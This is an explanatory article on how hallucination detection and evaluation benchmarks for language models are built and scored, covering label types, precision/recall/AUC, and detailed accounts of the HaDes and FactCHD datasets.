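# Token-level and fact-conflict hallucination benchmarks for language models: how they are built and what they measure

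## What a hallucination dataset contains

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Researchers call content in this text a hallucination when it is false or when the material it should be based on does not support it. A hallucination dataset is a collection of texts in which people or programs have marked such content. Its main use is to test detectors, which are programs (often language models themselves) that look for hallucinations. A hospital or law firm that uses a chatbot cannot check every answer by hand. It might use a detector instead, but only if it knows how many errors the detector misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Measuring both requires texts whose errors are already known.

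### One record

Datasets differ in layout, but their records contain much the same information. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) merges six human-labelled datasets into one collection of 6,461 records, using only four main fields: the user's question or instruction, a context, the model's response, and a list of the hallucinated spans. The context is source text, such as an article to summarise or a passage to answer from. A span is a continuous stretch of words or characters. Some of the original records had no source text because the model had answered from memory, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve a text that answers the question.

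*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical record from its dataset, which covers retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and the model answers from them. The question is how to prepare for an ultrasound. One retrieved passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's response recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". It has merged the two date ranges, an error that a reader without the passage would be unlikely to notice. The annotation contains the wrong span, its type ("evident conflict") and a reason that compares the wording of the passage with that of the response.

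A shorter example, from *FactCHD* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023), makes it easier to compare the kinds of label. A user asked ChatGPT who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. Cut to ten words, ChatGPT's answer was "The mother of Afonso II was Queen Urraca of Castile." His mother was in fact Dulce of Barcelona.

A response-level label is one verdict for the whole answer, here "non-factual". A span label picks out the words that are wrong, "Urraca of Castile", usually by position: characters 35 to 51. Token labels give every token a 1 if it belongs to a hallucination and a 0 if it does not. With each word taken as one token, they look like this:

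| The | mother | of | Afonso | II | was | Queen | Urraca | of | Castile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Queen" has the label 0 because Afonso's mother, Dulce, was also a queen. Another annotator could reasonably treat the title as part of the wrong name and mark four words instead of three.

Span labels are easy to convert into token or sentence labels. Under Huang and Lane's rule, a token or sentence gets a 1 if it overlaps any marked span, so one wrong name makes a sentence of any length count as hallucinated. A sentence label can't be converted back into spans without new work, because the verdict "non-factual" doesn't identify which words are wrong.

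### False or unsupported

The record might also contain a source passage that makes the same mistake of giving Urraca as the mother. If the user asked the model to answer from that passage and it did, its answer is faithful but false. An answer is faithful if it agrees with and is supported by a given source text, whether or not that source is true. It is factual if it agrees with facts about the world. An annotator checking faithfulness would therefore write ten zeros under the sentence, while one checking factuality would keep the three ones.

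The opposite case, content that is true but has no support in the source, is more common in practice. Niu and colleagues label it as hallucination because models often get unsupported details wrong, partly due to outdated knowledge. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention this, the annotator marks the claim, even though it may well be right. Niu and colleagues also flag these spans as "implicit_true" so that users with a looser standard can separate them from the rest.

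Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) were more lenient in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and allowed a summary to add background knowledge if it was correct. One model, for example, correctly added the year 2016 to a London mayoral election that the article had left undated. But over 90% of the content that went beyond the article was wrong, so the strict and lenient standards would usually have led to the same label for the systems of 2020. Current models know far more, so the two standards probably lead to different labels more often now.

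Researchers who work on different tasks can disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true. They propose that each benchmark specify what it treats as true, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

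Several taxonomies try to bring order to this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, divide hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. The journal version of the survey, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), has an example of each:

- Input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a text about "my friend Hill", and the summary is about Lucas.
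- Context-conflicting hallucination departs from what the model itself wrote earlier. An answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts with Adam Silver and later calls him Stern, the name of a previous commissioner.
- Fact-conflicting hallucination departs from established knowledge about the world. The example is Afonso II and Queen Urraca.

Zhang and colleagues also classify anything nobody can verify as fact-conflicting hallucination. They do this to have a workable rule, and they acknowledge that others would exempt some cases, such as a plausible idea for a research paper.

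When there is a source text, an older division separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source can neither confirm nor refute. Maynez and colleagues applied this division to summaries. They classed "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because the article mentioned Khan only as a likely candidate, and the added year 2016 as extrinsic, although it was correct. If the record on Afonso II came with an accurate passage naming Dulce as his mother, the Urraca answer would be an intrinsic hallucination. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prefer a broader split into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes that split as the common one.

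Papers define some terms differently, notably "extrinsic". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data, so a false answer that matches that data is not a hallucination. Its example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. The correct answer is Paris, but Tokyo matches the training data, so *HalluLens* counts the answer as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. Similarly, if a model's training data consistently gave Urraca as the mother of Afonso II, that answer would not be a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition, but Zhang and colleagues would still call it fact-conflicting.

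Bang and colleagues judge hallucination against a model's training data because it is a fixed body of text, whereas facts about the world can be disputed. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, so they build their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

### How a detector is tested

Researchers test a detector by giving it the record without the labels. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave each detector the response and the original instruction, if there was one, and added the source text only when the task was to find conflicts with it. A detector may return a verdict, a list of spans, or a probability that the response contains a hallucination. A script then compares this output with the labels.

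Chen and colleagues ran two detectors on the Afonso II answer. A Llama 2 model that they trained on their own dataset classified the answer as factual. ChatGPT with a search engine found an encyclopaedia entry that names Queen Dulcia as the mother, and classified the answer as non-factual. Chen and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a method for combining detectors, so it cannot show which detector is better in general, which would require scoring both on many records.

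The usual scores treat "hallucinated" as the positive class. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged items that are errors, and recall ($R$) is the share of errors that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Under the token labels in the table above, a detector that flags "Queen Urraca of Castile" has flagged all three hallucinated words and one clean word, so its recall is 1, its precision is 3/4 and its F1 is about 0.86. A detector that flags only "Urraca" has a recall of 1/3, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.5, although most readers would say that both detectors had found the mistake.

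Accuracy, the share of items that the detector labels correctly, is a poor measure of a detector when hallucinations are rare. In the SHAM-Bench records where a model answered a question from a given passage, about 4% of the words in a response are hallucinated on average. A detector that never flagged anything would label roughly 96% of those words correctly, but its recall and F1 would be zero.

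Detectors with the same score can also make different kinds of mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated responses and the share of clean responses that a detector classifies correctly. On responses from RAGTruth, two of their detectors tied at about 82.7%. pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. A newsroom that wants every doubtful sentence checked would choose gpt-6-sol, and a company that needs few false alarms would choose pplx.

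AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. It requires a detector that gives each item a number, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. The letters stand for "area under the curve", and some papers write AUROC. The curve plots the share of hallucinated items caught against the share of clean items wrongly flagged as the cut-off for flagging changes. If a detector gives the Urraca answer 0.4 and a correct answer naming Dulce 0.1, it has ranked the pair correctly but would flag neither at a cut-off of 0.5.

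### Benchmarks that test the model instead

Many hallucination benchmarks measure how often a language model hallucinates when answering questions, rather than how well a detector finds hallucinations. Huang, Yu and colleagues call these hallucination evaluation benchmarks, and call those that test detectors hallucination detection benchmarks. A detection benchmark includes a fixed set of responses for detectors to judge, whereas an evaluation benchmark requires new responses from each model tested, which a person or an automated grader then has to grade.

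Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark of the evaluation kind. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions, which models must answer without documents or tools, under an instruction to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. If the question about Afonso II were in the set, "Urraca" would be incorrect and "I don't know" would be not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

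$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of questions that the model declined. Correct answers do not enter into it. GPT-5, at its "high" setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on about half of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%), which is bad enough but a good deal less than 81%.

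A model can lower this rate by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of them. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions. Huang and Lane instead use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of words in a response that are marked, which is 3 out of 10 for the Afonso II answer.

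Evaluation benchmarks still depend on detection. In AA-Omniscience, a grading model acts as the detector and is given the correct answer. Jackson and colleagues chose this model because its grades agreed more closely with human grades than those of the other models they tried.

### The choices behind a benchmark

Whoever builds a benchmark for detectors has to make five choices, and the record on Afonso II could have come out differently at each.

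The hallucinations in a dataset can be natural or inserted. The Urraca mistake is natural because ChatGPT made it while answering an ordinary question. It would be an inserted hallucination if a researcher had produced the same ten words by swapping a name in a true sentence or telling a model to write something false. HaDes, a dataset from 2022, contains altered Wikipedia text with labels on words. ChatGPT wrote FactCHD's answers on request, some true and some in conflict with known facts. Inserting errors is easy, but Niu and colleagues warn that inserted hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones.

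The builder also needs a reference, the text or record that the labeller checks the response against. The answer "Urraca" is wrong when checked against an encyclopaedia but right when checked against the faulty passage. Without a reference, a labeller must rely on memory, and few people know enough about the queens of medieval Portugal to judge this answer.

The labels can apply to tokens, spans, sentences or whole responses, and the labeller can be a trained annotator, a crowd worker or another language model. These two choices affect each other. Almost anyone who has looked up Dulce will agree that the answer is wrong, but a labeller who has to mark the wrong words must also judge whether "Queen" is part of the error.

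The remaining choice is how to score a detector. The detector that flagged only "Urraca" has an F1 of 0.5 on this record when scored by token and 1 when scored by sentence.

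## HaDes: word labels on altered Wikipedia text

HaDes (from "hallucination detection dataset") is a collection of Wikipedia passages in which a language model has replaced some of the words. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, asked crowd workers whether the replacements had changed the facts. They chose altered text after a pilot in which annotators struggled to agree about passages written by GPT-3, which had no original to compare against. Liu and colleagues published the final version of the paper in 2022 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

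Each record has one marked word or phrase, the target, and a detector has to decide whether it is a hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues' repository, a woman gives birth to her first child in 1933, but her friends attend her funeral in July 1926. The target is "funeral", and it is labeled 1, meaning hallucination. A careful reader can find this mistake without looking anything up, because the funeral takes place before the child is born.

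HaDes marks the words to be judged, which makes the detector's task easier than searching a whole response for errors. In a HaDes version of the record on Afonso II, the detector would receive the sentence with "Urraca" marked and classify that word as hallucinated or not. The rest of the passage has no labels, even though it usually contains other replacements.

### Replacing the words

Liu and colleagues built HaDes from the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, excluding those with fewer than five sentences. They left the first two sentences of each passage unchanged so that a detector would always have some intact context, and altered the rest in three steps called MASK, REPLACE and RANK.

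MASK hides randomly chosen words from the third sentence onwards. It normally hides single words, but it hides a name such as "San Diego" as a whole. It does not hide punctuation or very common words such as "the".

REPLACE fills the gaps using BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. BERT fills a longer gap from left to right, one token at a time, keeping the number of tokens the same. Each new token is drawn at random from BERT's ten most probable predictions and can't be the original token. Liu and colleagues tried several sampling methods on 30 passages each and chose this one as a compromise between variety and coherence.

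The RANK step is meant to avoid clumsy passages. Replacements that each fit their own sentence can make little sense together, so Liu and colleagues produced 20 altered versions of every passage and kept the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the version with the lowest perplexity is usually the most fluent.

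One HaDes example concerns Operation Valkyrie, a German emergency plan from the Second World War that conspirators adapted to seize power. Labourers "working in" German factories became labourers "employed by" them, and a plan to "disarm" the SS became a plan "to directly attack" it. The annotators accepted the first replacement as consistent with the original and marked the second as a hallucination. The second could replace one word with three, presumably because BERT splits "disarm" into three tokens.

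### Choosing the cases to label

The three steps produced about a million altered passages. Crowd workers earned 15 cents per judgement, and each case needed between four and six judgements. At that rate, the 71,226 judgements used for HaDes cost about $10,700. Labelling one target in every passage would have cost more than $800,000, so Liu and colleagues had to choose which passages to label.

HaDes was labelled in 14 rounds, which grew from about 200 cases to about 4,000. The first round was a random sample. After each round, a BERT-based detector trained on all the labels collected so far selected the next batch. This was done to make the classes roughly equal, since around 90% of the cases in the early rounds were hallucinations, and to avoid paying for labels on the many cases that were too easy.

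HaDes excludes several kinds of easy cases. It leaves out cases that the detector gave a very high or very low probability of being a hallucination. It also leaves out replacements that another model, RoBERTa, rated as almost identical in meaning to the original (a cosine similarity above 0.9), since these were probably paraphrases. Finally, it leaves out a large share of the cases in which one name or date replaced another. For example, replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" is certainly wrong, so that case was removed, but a case that replaced "today" with "Tuesday" could stay because it might be right.

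HaDes is harder than a random sample of altered words would be, especially for BERT, because the remaining cases are ones that a BERT-based detector could not classify with confidence. Liu and colleagues then tested BERT, among other models, on HaDes, and its score is probably well below what it would get on unfiltered replacements.

Removing names and dates has a different effect, because language models often get these wrong in ordinary use. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke down language models' errors by entity type and found especially high rates for numbers and dates. In HaDes, only about 10% of the targets are named entities, a category that here includes dates. A detector could therefore do well on HaDes and still be poor at catching a wrong year.

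### Balancing the classes

The detector also helped balance the classes. Liu and colleagues kept every candidate it predicted to be consistent, but only a fraction $R$ of those it predicted to be hallucinations. The right value of $R$ depends on how often the detector is wrong.

Let $TP$ be the number of hallucinations that the detector flags and $FN$ the number that it misses. Let $FP$ be the number of consistent replacements that it flags by mistake and $TN$ the number that it correctly leaves alone. After subsampling, the hallucinations should equal the consistent replacements:

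$$R \cdot TP + FN = R \cdot FP + TN, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{TN - FN}{TP - FP}$$

Nobody knows these counts for candidates without labels. The labels from earlier rounds do, however, allow an estimate of three rates: the true positive rate $\alpha = TP/(TP+FN)$, the true negative rate $\beta = TN/(TN+FP)$ and the precision $\gamma = TP/(TP+FP)$. Each of the other counts can then be written as a multiple of $TP$:

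$$FN = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,TP, \qquad FP = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,TP, \qquad TN = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,FP = \frac{\beta(1-\gamma)}{(1-\beta)\gamma}\,TP$$

Putting these into the formula for $R$ cancels $TP$. Multiplying the top and bottom by $\alpha\gamma(1-\beta)$ then gives

$$R = \frac{\alpha\beta(1-\gamma) - (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)\gamma}{(2\gamma-1)\,\alpha(1-\beta)} = \frac{-2\alpha\beta\gamma + \alpha\beta + \beta\gamma + \alpha\gamma - \gamma}{(2\gamma-1)\,\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

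The paper gives the second form. With a true positive rate of 0.9, a true negative rate of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9, the first form equals $(0.072 - 0.018)/0.144 = 0.375$.

A batch of 3,000 candidates with these rates confirms the result. The detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 hallucinations and 200 of the 1,000 consistent replacements. Keeping 37.5% of the flagged cases leaves 675 hallucinations and 75 consistent replacements. Adding the 200 unflagged hallucinations and 800 unflagged consistent replacements brings each class to 875.

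The method doesn't always have a solution. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 candidates were hallucinations, as in the early rounds, and the detector had the same true positive and true negative rates. It would miss 270 hallucinations and correctly pass only 240 consistent replacements. Hallucinations would still be in the majority even if Liu and colleagues threw out every flagged case, so the formula gives a negative $R$. Precision also changes with the mix of cases, so an estimate from earlier rounds is reliable only if the new candidates have a similar mix. The final balance was close to even, with 54.5% hallucinations.

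### What the dataset contains

Liu and colleagues labelled 12,719 cases and kept the 10,954 on which the annotators reached a consensus (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.87). They used 8,754 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 for testing. Earlier filters had already removed cases that were easy for a model, and dropping the disputed cases removed many that were hard for people. The remaining cases are therefore typically clear to a person who can see the original text but difficult for a BERT-based detector that works without it.

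Some of the hallucinations contradict the passage they are in. For example, a Colombian cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 was "born" in April 1992, where the original said "died". Others conflict with common sense, such as a pension scheme that pays its benefits at "death" instead of at retirement. A third kind takes specialist knowledge to detect. One passage gives an officer the acting rank of "brigadier general", and nothing in the sentence shows that the original said "major general". A detector without a reference can identify the first two kinds from the text, but it can only guess at the third unless it has already learned the fact.

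A detector can also use the type of word to predict the label. About two thirds of the replaced verbs are consistent with the original, presumably because verbs such as "make" and "create" are often interchangeable. Most replaced adjectives and adverbs are hallucinations, as are over 90% of the replaced named entities. A detector that labeled every verb consistent and flagged everything else would do clearly better than chance without checking any facts.

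### The baseline scores

Liu and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the offline setting, the detector sees the text on both sides of the target, as it would when checking a finished answer. In the online setting, it sees only the text before the target, as it would when checking an answer while the model is still writing it. A check at that stage might be able to stop a false word from appearing.

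Two of the detectors were simple classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM). They used features such as the target's probability, its part of speech and how often it occurs with its neighbours. The others were language models with 335 to 355 million parameters: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. Liu and colleagues froze these models and trained only a small classifier on top of each, because that had worked best for BERT on the validation set. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so it appears only in the online setting.

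All figures in the table are percentages. The precision, recall and first F1 columns are for hallucinations as the positive class, and the last column gives the F1 for consistent targets.

| Setting | Detector | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Logistic regression | 62.3 | – | 62.1 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 66.9 |
| Offline | SVM | 63.7 | – | 65.1 | 49.7 | 56.3 | 68.9 |
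| Offline | BERT | 71.9 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Offline | RoBERTa | 72.8 | 78.7 | 71.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| Offline | XLNet | 72.3 | 78.9 | 74.1 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| Online | GPT-2 | 71.6 | 77.7 | 71.9 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 |
| Online | BERT | 71.0 | 78.8 | 71.1 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 73.6 |
| Online | RoBERTa | 70.7 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| Online | XLNet | 70.1 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 73.3 |

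Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 60.3 for logistic regression, but the precision and recall they report give 56.1, so one of the three numbers must be wrong.

The language models reach an accuracy of about 70 to 73%. To judge that figure, one needs to know what a detector would get by always giving the same answer. The paper gives no class balance for the test set, but the recalls imply one. Accuracy is the average of the recalls for the two classes, weighted by class size. If $q$ is the share of consistent targets, the offline results for XLNet, which correctly passed 80.13% of the consistent targets, give

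$$72.33 = 80.13\,q + 63.60\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \approx 0.528$$

The other detectors' scores give nearly the same value, and the percentages fit a test set of 634 consistent targets and 566 hallucinations. A detector that always answered "not a hallucination" would therefore be 52.8% accurate. The language models score 17 to 20 points higher than this, and the simple classifiers 9 to 11 points higher. The dataset as a whole has more hallucinations than consistent targets, so a detector that always gave the more common answer in the training data would be only 47.2% accurate on the test set.

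The differences between the language models are small. RoBERTa leads BERT by 11 cases out of 1,200 offline, and Liu and colleagues see no clear winner in that setting. They found that GPT-2's online advantage in accuracy and F1 was statistically significant over five runs.

### How much the context helps

Giving BERT the text after the target (the offline setting) raised its F1 on hallucinations from 67.8 to 70.9, but its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold for flagging, fell slightly from 78.8 to 78.6. BERT flagged more targets offline, catching 44 more hallucinations and raising 33 more false alarms. Most of its F1 gain therefore seems to come from a lower threshold, which one could also have set in the online setting, without the later text. RoBERTa and XLNet did get better at ranking, with AUC gains of 1.7 and 2.3 points.

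Liu and colleagues also limited BERT to windows of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 tokens of context. Performance rose quickly up to about 80 tokens and then levelled off. The advantage of the offline setting was largest at around 75 tokens and vanished below 20 and above 150. Liu and colleagues suggest that a very short window contains too little information in either direction, while in a long one the preceding text may be enough.

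This is encouraging for checks that run while a model writes. But HaDes may not be a good guide to how much later text helps detect errors in practice. After BERT replaces a word, the rest of the passage still describes the original facts and can contradict the replacement. When a model makes a mistake while writing, it often continues in line with the mistake, so the later text supports it.

### Why the hallucinated words were more probable

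Liu and colleagues used BERT, without training it on their labels, to calculate the average word probability of each target in HaDes. The mean was higher for hallucinations ($5.85 \times 10^{-8}$) than for consistent replacements ($1.30 \times 10^{-8}$), whereas many detectors are built on the assumption that a model gives hallucinated words a lower probability than correct ones. Entropy, which measures how undecided BERT is about a position, was also higher for hallucinations (2.58 against 1.78), as one would expect.

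Their explanation is that machine-written text diverges from human writing because a model keeps reinforcing what it has already produced, and that many of its overconfident choices would therefore be hallucinations. That may well happen in long generated texts, but BERT only replaced scattered words in passages written by people, so it had little output of its own to reinforce.

The way the dataset was built doesn't explain why hallucinated words have a higher mean probability than consistent ones. BERT chose the replacements in both classes from its own ten most probable candidates and then rated them, which could explain why targets in general are probable, but not why the classes differ. The mix of word types doesn't explain the difference either. Verbs are mostly consistent and have low probabilities, which could lower the mean for consistent words, but hallucinated verbs still have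 a higher mean than consistent verbs (2.51 against 0.69, in units of $10^{-8}$). The same is true of nouns (6.98 against 1.68) and of every other word type that Liu and colleagues list.

BERT's role might still matter indirectly. When the context almost dictates a word, BERT gives most of the probability to the original, which can't be used as the replacement. The alternatives share the little that is left, and they are often near-synonyms that annotators would accept. When the context leaves many options open, as with a person's birthplace, each alternative gets more probability and nearly all of them are false. Hallucinations would then have both higher probability and higher entropy, as Liu and colleagues observed. Testing this would require the probabilities of the original words, which they do not report.

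The numbers are also suspicious. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so the average probability of a token picked at random is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. That is more than 500 times the mean for hallucinations, even though the replacements came from BERT's top ten predictions. Either the units are wrong or the figures measure something other than the probability of a word in its context. The standard deviations are several times the means, so a few large values may account for much of the gap.

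Later studies also found problems with relying on word probabilities alone. In *MultiHaluDet* (2026), detectors that used only simple probability or entropy measures had AUCs between 41.1 and 49.7, no better than guessing. *HalluEntity*, which covers 17 language models, reports that methods based on individual token probabilities tend to flag too much text as hallucinated.

### The German version

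For *anHalten*, Herrlein, Hung and Glavaš (2024) translated part of HaDes into German to test whether a detector trained in one language works in another. They used the 1,000 validation cases and 876 of the training cases, because Liu and colleagues had never published the test labels. They translated the text with the service DeepL, and a native speaker corrected the result.

XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, had an accuracy of 62.8% offline and 63.7% online on the German cases after training only on English ones. It flagged far too many targets. Offline, it caught 84.9% of the hallucinations but labeled only 41.9% of the consistent targets correctly. Adding the 876 German training cases raised its accuracy to 67.8% offline and 67.3% online. The offline AUC rose only from 72.9 to 74.7, so the German cases seem mainly to have corrected the threshold for flagging a target. Training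 on 6,344 uncorrected machine translations instead gave similar accuracies of 66.4% offline and 67.7% online.

Herrlein and colleagues also tested how much the detector depended on word type by balancing the two classes within nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that guessing from the part of speech would no longer help. In the online setting, accuracy was 58.4% on nouns, 52.2% on verbs and 65.8% on adjectives, though there were only 62 adjectives. The detector flagged 15.7% of the hallucinated verbs, apparently because it had learned that a replaced verb is usually harmless. Part of its score on the full dataset must therefore come from the uneven mix of word types, and the same is probably true of the English baselines.

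### Later use and later datasets

There appear to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 on HaDes itself. The scores above are for small models from 2018 to 2020, and it is unknown how a current model would score.

Researchers still use the HaDes detection method. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tested it on answers that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave to three sets of factual questions. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of answers that are hallucinated, not 0.5. The HaDes method scored between 0.46 and 0.69. The paper's own method, which asks a model questions about each key fact and checks whether its answers match the text, scored higher in all six comparisons, from 0.66 to 0.84. Liu and colleagues had tried their detector on natural text only as an illustration, with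 one GPT-3 passage about a farming census. It flagged some phrases that don't match the real census, but one passage is too little text to calculate a meaningful score.

Newer datasets of altered text use stronger models to insert the errors. *SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) started from scientific papers published between 2018 and 2021, before the widespread use of language models in academic writing. GPT-4o-mini changed words, sentences or whole paragraphs, or made harmless edits for the class without hallucinations. The dataset has 62,596 paragraphs. As in HaDes, both classes contain machine edits, so a detector can't tell the classes apart just by recognizing machine-edited text.

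Hossain and colleagues selected their cases differently from Liu and colleagues. They had the model write five versions of each paragraph, then scored each version on fluency and on similarity to the original paragraph and to the paper's abstract. As the hallucinated example, they kept a fluent version with low similarity, which favours large changes over subtle ones.

They then tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best, Phi-4, correctly classified 82.1% of paragraphs as containing a hallucination or not. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 72.9%, and four of the six models scored below that. When the models also had to name the level of the change, none correctly labelled more than 2.4% of the word-level cases. Phi-4 had flagged 81.8% of these cases in the simpler test, so its main difficulty was naming the level, although Hossain and colleagues conclude that word-level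 cases are the hardest to detect.

Qiu and colleagues also used Wikipedia text for part of HaluCheck, a dataset in English and Chinese. Language models altered chosen spans to three degrees, from obvious to subtle, and a detector has to judge whether a text contains an error, locate it and correct it. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged whether a text contained a hallucination about 84% of the time, while most of the other 13 models scored between 50% and 70%. An answer of "uncertain" earns half a point, so a model that always gave it would score 50%. Almost all the models did much worse at locating and correcting the error, two tasks that HaDes does not include.

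## FactCHD: answers that conflict with known facts

In FactCHD, a detector judges a whole answer, rather than one marked word as in HaDes. It receives a question and an answer, and has to output FACTUAL or NON-FACTUAL followed by an explanation. It gets no source text, so it must rely on what it learned in training or look the facts up.

One question in FactCHD is whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are longer, and the answer given is the Pyrenees. The correct output is NON-FACTUAL, with the explanation that the Alps are 1,200 kilometres long and the Pyrenees 491. Chen and colleagues call this explanation an evidence chain, and each item in the dataset has one. They presented the final version of FactCHD in 2024 at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

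### Four patterns

The questions follow four patterns, which differ in how many facts a detector needs and what it has to do with them.

| Pattern | Question (shortened) | True answer | False answer | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Was the Renaissance a period in European history? | Yes | No | 4,451 |
| Multi-hop | When did the university that Yao Ming's wife attended open? | 1952 | 1954 | 1,013 |
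| Comparison | Who is taller, Chris Paul or Franklin D. Roosevelt? | Roosevelt | Paul | 706 |
| Set operation | Which English-language films did Tom Cruise produce and Hans Zimmer score? | *Mission: Impossible II* and *The Last Samurai* | *Top Gun* and *Jerry Maguire* | 790 |

A detector needs a single fact for a vanilla question. For the multi-hop question, it has to know that the basketball player Yao Ming is married to Ye Li, that she attended Shanghai University of Sport, and that the university opened in 1952. A comparison requires two values and a judgement about which is larger, and a set operation requires a list of things that meet several conditions.

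FactCHD has 51,383 training items and 6,960 test items. Vanilla questions make up 64% of the test set, so an overall score mostly reflects how well a detector handles single facts.

### How the dataset came about

Chen and colleagues first wrote some questions by hand and collected answers from three open models, ChatGLM, Alpaca and Vicuna. They labelled these answers themselves and used them as a guide to what real hallucinations look like. They then produced the dataset itself on a larger scale, in two ways.

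The facts for the multi-hop, comparison and set-operation patterns come from Wikidata, a general knowledge graph, and PrimeKG, a medical one. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as ("Yao Ming", "spouse", "Ye Li"). A program started at one entry and followed several links to collect a small group of connected facts. ChatGPT then used these facts to write a question with a correct and an incorrect answer.

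For the vanilla pattern, the facts come from already labeled claims in five fact-checking datasets: FEVER, Climate-FEVER, Health-FEVER, COVID-Fact and SciFact. ChatGPT was given a claim, such as the false one about the Renaissance, and asked to write a question that the claim would answer. Supported claims became FACTUAL answers and refuted claims became NON-FACTUAL answers. So ChatGPT seems to have written the answers for only about 36% of the test items, although the task is supposedly to judge what language models write.

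The prompts for incorrect answers suggest inventing information or reasoning badly, among other errors. They also allow an answer that is "too general or too specific", which may still be true. For example, if someone asks when the university opened, "in the twentieth century" is true but unhelpful. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a stricter set of labelling rules, which count an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or itself, or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name or a date. Under these rules, a vague answer can be incorrect without being a hallucination.

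Chen and colleagues compared five samples per pattern with the real answers they had collected, and revised the prompts until at least 95% of the output matched in style and form. A program then removed 1,542 near-duplicates from the training data and 832 from the test data. ChatGPT was given the question, the answer, the underlying facts and the correct label, and wrote the evidence chains to justify that label.

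Finally, annotators in groups of three checked the items, using search engines where necessary, and voted on which to discard. Their agreement on the test set was 0.858. They removed 258 test items (3.6%) and 565 training items (1.1%). Both sets came from the same process and should have started with similar error rates, so the training set probably still contains a larger share of mistakes.

Some of the printed examples are also doubtful. An answer that gives the budget of the film *Poseidon* as $160 million is labeled NON-FACTUAL in one place and FACTUAL in another, where a retrieved line confirms the figure. One of the labels must be wrong, though it could be a misprint in the paper rather than an error in the data.

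### Scoring the verdict

FactCHD has two scores, FactCls for the verdict and ExpMatch for the explanation. Chen and colleagues define FactCls as "micro F1" with NON-FACTUAL as the positive class, which is slightly ambiguous because micro F1 over both classes would equal accuracy.

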